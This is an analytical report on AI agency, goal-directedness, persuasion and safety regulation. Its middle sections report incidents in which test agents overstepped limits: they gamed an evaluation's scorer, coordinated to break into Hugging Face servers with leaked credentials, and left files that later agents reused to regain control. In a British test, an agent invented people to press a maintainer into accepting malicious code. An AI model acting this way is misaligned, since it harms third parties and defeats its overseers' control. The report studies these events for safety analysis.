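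The hard part is estimating what a model could do. In the tower task the model doesn't know the blocks' heights. It can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. For a block 8 cm high, that is an error of about 0.8 cm, which falls to 0.2 cm if the model averages sixteen readings. The researchers estimated the best achievable result in three steps:

1. They asked the model to do nothing except find the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many attempts.
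2. In a simulation, they took blocks of known height and added an error from this record to each one.
3. They picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest and noted the true height of the resulting tower. The average over 10,000 simulations was their estimate.

A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Separate tests measured how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it could evaluate them, and whether it could pick the best. A third task required the model to build the towers as well, while the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined all of these.

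Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

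Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But testing eight models on one kind of task can't establish whether goal-directedness generally increases with ability.

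Conversation length wasn't the main reason the models underperformed. When Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only a little, and they stayed well below what its skills allowed.

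The score can miss a lack of effort that is equal across tasks. If a model takes only one reading per block even when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its skill, and it can then score 1 in the larger task without trying any harder. They assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible but hard to check. A model might also take too few readings because it misjudges how many it needs, not because it lacks motivation.

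The results also exclude models that reason at length before answering. The researchers tried some, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Later models can complete much longer tasks, so the 2025 scores may not apply to them.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

Everitt and colleagues gave every model a goal. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and co-authors instead looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and tested whether each model's answers fitted a single utility function. They report that the answers become more coherent as models become more capable, and describe the result as an emergent value system.

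Coherent answers are very unlikely to arise by chance if there are many outcomes. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If a model chooses one outcome from each pair, there are about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, and only 3.6 million of them are consistent with a ranking of all ten outcomes. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts. A utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense also has to cover gambles.

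But answers can be coherent without reflecting any goal the model has. A program that always picked the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would have a perfectly coherent ranking. More realistically, a language model might give the answer it predicts a thoughtful person would give. Better knowledge of people's opinions would then make its answers more coherent. Mazeika and co-authors ask whether models are "merely parroting opinions". Rising coherence isn't enough to answer that question without evidence that the preferences also guide what models do.

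In a thought experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a user asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number. If the user repeats the game with identical text up to that question, and with no randomness in the earlier replies, the model is in the same state each time. Yet it may answer seven in one game and four in the next, because it picks the words of its final answer partly at random. Its state before the question therefore can't have determined the number. A stated preference may likewise form only when somebody asks for it. But a model that gives the same answer in hundreds of attempts at least has a stable tendency to answer that way.

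Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the use of opinion surveys to find out which culture's values a language model shares. Researchers who use surveys this way assume that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three, concluded that survey methods have significant limitations, and called for systematic checks of whether results hold up.

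Their criticism and the claim of growing coherence can both be right. A model might consistently rank a forest above a museum when it has to choose between them, but the museum above the forest when it has to score each out of ten. Each method would produce a coherent ranking, but the two rankings would conflict. Since Khan and colleagues studied cultural values, their results cast doubt on the survey method more than on any particular finding in *Utility Engineering*. Researchers could try to resolve the dispute by working out a model's utilities from one form of question, then using them to predict its answers to differently worded questions and its choices in tasks where it has to act. If the utilities predicted the answers but not the choices, they would describe how the model talks about outcomes but not what it pursues.

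### Persuading people

A model can influence people without having consistent values or a goal of its own. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The comparison with canvassers is the more informative of the two. People can easily tell a researcher that they have changed their minds, but donating costs them money, and canvassers persuade strangers to give for a living. The result also shows that these systems now have at least one of the abilities that politicians use, persuasion. High scores in mathematics or coding would not have been a good reason to expect this, because among people intelligence is only weakly related to popularity and success in negotiation.

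Persuasion is only one part of power. Success at winning donations doesn't show that a system could hold together a coalition or persuade guarded people to act against their own interests. A donor makes one decision, often with little effect on the rest of their life, while a president depends on officials, soldiers and voters who keep cooperating for years, talk to one another and listen to rivals. A system also needs access to people before it can persuade them. The researchers arranged the conversations here, but a company with millions of users could provide far more.

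### Goals that nobody assigned

The block and grid experiments tested how models pursue goals that researchers had written into the prompt. Good performance shows that a model can adopt a goal and pursue it with some persistence, which is enough for the weaker version of the agency view. It doesn't show what the model would pursue if nobody gave it a task.

One of Arghal and colleagues' experiments comes closer to answering that question. In some grids, the model had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong steps were towards it. In other grids, one of two equally short routes passed the key, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys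 with progress in games.

Nobody instructed the model to collect useless keys, but it may do so out of habit rather than to achieve a goal. Blocking the direct route to a key would help distinguish the two. If the model took a detour to reach the key, and kept doing so even when this made it fail the assigned task, it would be choosing its steps because they led to the key. If it only drifted towards nearby keys, habit would be the better explanation.

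Training may also give a model goals that compete with the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring after one reading might do so because of this training, in which case its low score for goal-directedness would partly reflect a different goal. Their method can't distinguish this from a lack of effort, because it measures progress only towards the goal in the prompt.

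*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* would not count an objective as a model's own if it came from the training data, the prompt or an assigned role. This gives reason to doubt that models in studies of oversight evasion have goals of their own whenever the researchers supplied the objective. But everything a model does comes from its training and its input, so a strict reading of this criterion would rule out such goals by definition.

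Researchers could instead test whether a goal persists when the instructions change. An experimenter could give a model fifty unrelated tasks, reword each one several times, and include in every task a chance to achieve the same outcome, such as getting more computing time, that the task doesn't require. A model that took the chance only when the prompt praised ambition would be following the prompt. If a model took it in nearly all the tasks, found new ways to achieve the outcome when the experimenter blocked the old ones, and did the assigned work less well as a result, it would have a goal that nobody had assigned in the experiment, whether or not the goal came from training.

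A single run isn't enough to show that a language model is pursuing a goal, because these models choose their words partly at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it would make the illegal trade and conceal it, although nothing in the system aims to mislead anyone. Experimenters therefore need to run the task many times and compare the results with those from versions in which the behaviour wouldn't serve the supposed goal.

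A negative result would apply only to the situations tested. A model that ignored spare computing time in fifty short office tasks might behave differently if it worked for several weeks with a budget and employees to direct.

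## What AI systems in use have done

Laboratory tasks are short, and little depends on the result. But businesses have used AI systems for several years, and the figures suggest that capable systems have had less effect than people would expect from their test scores. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into a real company's computers during a test, which suggests that such systems can also do much more than their operators intend.

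### Test scores and business results

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, so gains can be compared in points but not as percentages. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch reported that the best score in September 2026 was that model's 167, up from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. The best score therefore rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year after that.

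Businesses are using AI more, but few have seen a clear benefit. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

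Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development, where AI systems are especially capable. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

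In these results, the effect of AI shrinks at each step that depends more on other people, which fits Patel's power objection. Writing code depends mostly on skill. A release also requires someone to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for it, and a download requires a stranger who wants the program.

Slow adoption would produce the same figures. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around them. A company that bought an AI system last year may still be working out which jobs to give it, and people who would use a program released last month may not have found it yet.

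If the cause is delay, firms that keep using the same model should get more out of it each year as they reorganise. If the limit is other people's trust and attention, their gains should level off, and a more capable model shouldn't help much. It isn't possible to tell from the existing figures which explanation is right, because the models kept changing while firms were learning to use them.

Earnings are also a poor measure of AI's effects. McKinsey counts a firm that saved a thousand dollars the same as one that doubled its profit, so the effects could have grown while the share stayed at 37%. And if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may pass the savings on to customers and leave earnings unchanged.

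### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that attacked the company belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without unrestricted internet access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI says it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

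Many of the 898 tasks seem to have no solution. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Agents stuck on such tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine its records for six days and could remove confidential details from what they published.

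On 10 July the agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had exposed on the internet. The next day they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator control over several groups of machines. They reached 41 servers, copied four private collections of code and read some private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

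### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked.

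Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
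| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough, because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail and relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI puts more weight on the second reason and says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Both accounts could be right about many of the agents, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

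Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, and a third kept using its stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete any of the company's machines.

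OpenAI gave each agent the goal of capturing a flag and told it how to do so. The agents pursued the goal but worked around the instructions on how to reach it. Their training helps to explain why. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting answers by unintended routes, and that they did this more often as training went on. The models may therefore have learned to pursue a passing score, which usually but not always requires doing the task as described.

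As instrumental convergence would predict, two-thirds of the agents in the table sought equipment or credentials, even though they had many different tasks. However, all the tasks involved hacking, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the incident doesn't show that agents with very different goals would behave alike. Some agents also didn't protect their own existence, and agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help others. This is consistent with Russell's example of the coffee robot, since an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to keep running.

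### What the agents gained and who stopped them

OpenAI gave the agents access to the shared software store, users of Hugging Face had left credentials in public, and the agents gained the rest of their access by finding previously unknown security flaws. For a day or two, they could have changed some of Hugging Face's private code or disrupted its machines. They had sought this power to fool the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they had found a general way to do so by 13 July.

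OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it had reported the matter to the police but still didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

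OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found agents already using the software store to exchange messages, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

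Hugging Face ended the agents' power by withdrawing their access. But some of the access they had gained to OpenAI's own systems outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. Sienicki and Sienicki also list persistence among their conditions of risk. In this case the files persisted, and other agents could use them after the original agents had stopped.

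### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a smaller incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
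|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

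AISI gave the agents the goal of solving the challenge and let them use the internet. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, the security team noticed unusual network traffic and ended all the runs within an hour.

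This agent gained very little power compared with those at Hugging Face. Those agents mostly had to get past software, which lets in anyone with the right credentials, whereas the agent in the British test had to persuade a person who could ask questions and refuse. The contrast supports Patel's view that power depends on trust, but also shows a limit to it. A password gives access because somebody once trusted its owner, and a skilled agent can use a stolen one without earning anyone's trust. One maintainer's refusal is also weak evidence that people are hard to fool, especially when AI systems are so good at getting strangers to donate money. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

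### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public offers to collaborate and accounts for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, a standard calculation would put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35%.

The agents at OpenAI influenced one another much more. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly to more than 90%. The 700 agents therefore didn't each decide independently, and a different discovery that morning might have led most of them to do something else.

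The number of agents that could have joined is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published an exact figure. The 1,200 agents that communicated would be 6% of 20,000 but 1.5% of 80,000. No one knows how many similar incidents have gone unnoticed. AISI learned of its own incident from a general security alarm, and OpenAI found earlier examples of unauthorised communication when it searched its old records.

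Any rate measured in a test would apply only to the conditions of that test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over a hundred times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of its public products. This is the company's own figure for its own safeguards. Even if it is right, ordinary use could produce more incidents than testing, because a thousand times as many runs at a hundredth of the rate would produce ten times as many incidents.

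The incidents show that agents can take such actions without anyone telling them to, but not that a similar event would end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence, including that people would fail to intervene and recover. In these cases people did intervene, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines.

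### How the copies worked together

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. They easily understood notes that would mean almost nothing to a person, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time left. The second agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

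The agents also developed rules for working together. They could pause or veto a risky change, and once an agent took charge of a shared file, only that agent was supposed to change it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them.

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing, which is a common problem in groups of people, although some agents focused on their own tasks. Many shared discoveries they had no use for themselves, and some risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose, because they believed they had already failed. But one agreed to end its run with a great deal of time left, after others had urged it to.

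Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer at work. Agents left behind programs that reported to the board, which showed the others part of what happened next. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much this cooperation helped the agents towards their goal and how much it distracted them.

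Some of it went wrong. Agents ignored holds and interfered with one another's work, and one allowed only about forty seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Cooperation also spread the mistaken belief that the scorer was strict. Newcomers picked up this belief from agents that had never seen the scorer judge anything, and hundreds of them then built their plans on it. This is an example of the blind spots that copies may share.

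It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from the agents being copies of one model and how much from training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes this habit spread to improvised channels. Some agents may also have treated messages from others as instructions. Researchers could test this by giving a similar message board to copies of a model without that training, and to a mix of models from different companies with it. If the mixed group cooperated and the untrained copies did not, training models to collaborate would be a greater concern than running many copies of one model.

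## What safety rules and tests measure

Current AI rules and tests measure things a company or regulator can check, such as a test score, the length of a task, or whether a system can change files without approval. None of them measures intelligence as such. Each covers part of what people mean by "intelligence", so the same system can be over the limit in one scheme and outside the scope of another.

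### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can use suitable tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

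GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it wrote a second test using 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

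The V8 results come from a version with the access that OpenAI plans to give people who defend computer systems, not from the ordinary product. This follows from the framework, under which testers should use the best software available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even those results count as a lower bound, because somebody may later build better tools. "Critical" therefore describes what Astra could do if well equipped, not what it tends to do or what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

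Access and behaviour enter the framework later, as safeguards. A company could argue that a Critical model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests, monitors would catch an attack, only trusted people can use it, or it lacks the permissions to do harm. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, has no threshold of its own and is only a subject for research.

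Tests of behaviour can rank models differently from tests of capability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never tried. But when AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber filters off, it completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Greater skill may explain why Astra completed more attacks than Sol, but not why it attempted any when it had attempted none in OpenAI's tests, so its behaviour must depend on the situation or on the version.

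A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A text-only model with no goals could do this by giving advice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds. The company's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These thresholds fit the cognitive view, since the danger comes from knowledge that a person then uses.

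The thresholds largely leave out social power. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a catastrophe that might involve neither, in which people gradually hand over important decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back.

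A threshold also depends on the company following through when a model reaches it. The 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It was also rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic had already dropped its own pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

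### The length of a task

METR's time horizon comes closer than most test scores to measuring control, because a model can finish a long task only by taking many steps and correcting its mistakes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

Task length is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the horizon is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes.

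A four-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work unattended for four hours, since it may finish the task in ten minutes. The measure also reveals little about how well a model copes with people who try to stop it, because the tasks usually don't include an opponent.

The most recent values are unreliable because the best models fail too few of the tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that its current tasks can't support measurements above that. METR needs enough tasks that the model fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a set had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the pass rate on them by 20 percentage points.

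A model's measured time horizon also depends on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Regulators couldn't use METR's tasks to enforce a law that applied to every model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

### Autonomy

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and, for objectives that may be "explicit or implicit", infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition is so broad that the mention of objectives excludes very little. A weather-forecasting program that learned from data is an AI system under the Act, because a prediction counts as an output, but a simple thermostat isn't, because it only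 follows a rule that a person wrote.

This definition covers only systems with autonomy, but a program that suggests a word and one that runs a factory both meet that condition. Other parts of the Act classify systems by use. For instance, software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, even if it never acts on the ranking. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough proxy for capability.

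*Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on performance and autonomy. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. Autonomy depends on whether people use the system as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work or a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but a hospital could use a superhuman diagnostic system only as a consultant. The scheme doesn't cover what an autonomous system can affect, so a program that plays chess by itself and one that trades shares by itself could have the same autonomy rating.

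Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems on four dimensions of agency. They rate autonomy on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment. Goal complexity includes the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones, and generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. The four systems they rate include Waymo's self-driving taxis and ChatGPT-3.5. The taxis directly affect traffic but can't do much else, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but could affect the world only through its readers. A single scale of agency would have to rank one above the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying one standard to such different systems would create unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others.

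These dimensions cover most of what this report calls agency, but they don't show whether a system's goals conflict with its users' goals, so a loyal assistant and a treacherous one could have identical profiles.

### Access and directness of impact

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is a public database of AI agents. Its first edition covers 67 systems, selected partly for "directness of impact", the ability to affect the world with little or no human mediation. It excludes anything that wasn't meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. Only 13 of the 67 systems had a published safety policy.

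The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), sets practical criteria for directness. A system must have write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them. It must also be able to choose its own tools and reliably use tools at least three times without help. Thirty products qualified. The index rates autonomy from 1, where the user directs everything, to 5, where the user only watches. Chat products are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5.

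One product can cover most of this range. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites in the same window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each product and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Four products had no documented way to stop them.

Write access is easy to check, but agents that have it differ widely in power. An agent that can edit one folder and an agent that can empty a bank account both pass the test. The index also omits systems that companies use only internally, which would exclude the research agents that broke into Hugging Face.

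### One model offered in two ways

Suppose a company sells the same model to hospital pharmacies in two forms. One is a text-only service that recommends which drugs to reorder, and a pharmacist places the order. The other is an agent that has an email address, a login to the supplier's website and a payment card, and places orders itself. The table shows how each scheme would probably classify the two forms.

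| Scheme | Text-only service | Agent with tools and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Same level as the agent | Same level, but the new tools may require a new safety review |
| METR's time horizon | No figure of its own, since it can't carry out the tasks | Roughly the model's figure, if its tools resemble METR's |
| EU AI Act's definition | AI system | AI system |
| *Levels of AGI* | Consultant | Same or better performance; up to fully autonomous agent |
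| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions | Broad generality, low autonomy and efficacy | Broad generality, higher autonomy and efficacy |
| Staufer and colleagues's index | Excluded | Included if it is a public, general-purpose product and meets the other criteria |

If the model mistakenly calls for 10,000 doses instead of 100, the pharmacist will probably notice before ordering, but the agent may already have paid. The schemes that rate autonomy or access reflect this difference. The capability thresholds reflect the fact that anyone who steals the model gets the same abilities whichever product it came from.

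The ratings in the table don't reflect how many people follow a model's advice. A text service that gives 5,000 hospitals the same bad recommendation could do more harm than an agent with one hospital's payment card. Elsewhere in the EU Act, the European Commission can consider how many people and businesses use a general-purpose model when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. Considering the number of users is closer to measuring power, because it includes what others may do as a result of the model's output.

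### Limits on building more capable systems

On the control view, restrictions on an AI system's tools may not last, because a system that steers well enough could find a way round them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to the development of more capable AI. Such a rule needs a measure that can be applied before a system exists, and the usual candidate is the amount of computing used in training. But more computing can increase a system's knowledge as well as its skill at steering. A strict limit could also stop anyone from building a large version of Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues propose.

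The strongest objection is that a limit would be hard to enforce for long. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that the cost keeps falling. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to keep that capability out of reach. It would then apply to many more companies and laboratories.

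*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions would gain only a few months because other countries and freely downloadable models soon catch up. Nuclear treaties could rely on the difficulty of getting enriched uranium, but according to the essay, AI has no equivalent.

This is a good argument against expecting one country to keep a capability to itself. It is a weaker argument against a worldwide halt, because catching up with a leader is easier than going beyond one that has stopped. Advanced chips may also be a bigger bottleneck than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, since very few companies can make them. But a worldwide halt would need China and the United States to agree on inspections, and a country that cheated could gain a great deal.

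### Limits on agency

If the danger comes from agency, governments could allow very capable predictors while restricting autonomous agents. They could require non-agentic designs for some uses, or human approval for important actions. Society would then keep much of AI's benefit to science and medicine.

The main difficulty is that developers can easily turn a capable non-agent into an agent. Almost all the products in the latest AI Agent Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of their makers added software to a model that another company had trained. With HubSpot's Breeze, a business can create an agent by filling in a template, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues rate that agent at level 5 when an event such as a database change starts it automatically. The makers of seven of the thirty products publish their agent software for anyone to reuse.

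These examples don't prove that every predictor would be as easy to convert, because developers had already trained many of the underlying models to follow instructions and use tools. A system like Scientist AI might make a clumsier agent, but its owner could still have a simple program act on its answers. A ban on autonomous agents would therefore have to cover what customers build, and couldn't rely on the original developer if the model was free to download.

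Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who has to approve all of an AI agent's actions will either start approving them without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. If an agent proposes 600 actions an hour, its supervisor has six seconds for each. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that use people's attention where it matters, such as audits, monitoring and automatic stops. A law that recognises only "automated" and "not automated" would give companies little reason to develop such methods.

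### Limits on access, and resilience

The power objection concerns what a system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, and want to intervene at the first. They borrow computer security's principle of least privilege, which is to give a system only the access its task requires. The pharmacy could give its agent a card with a low spending limit, restrict it to approved suppliers, and allow staff a day to cancel any order.

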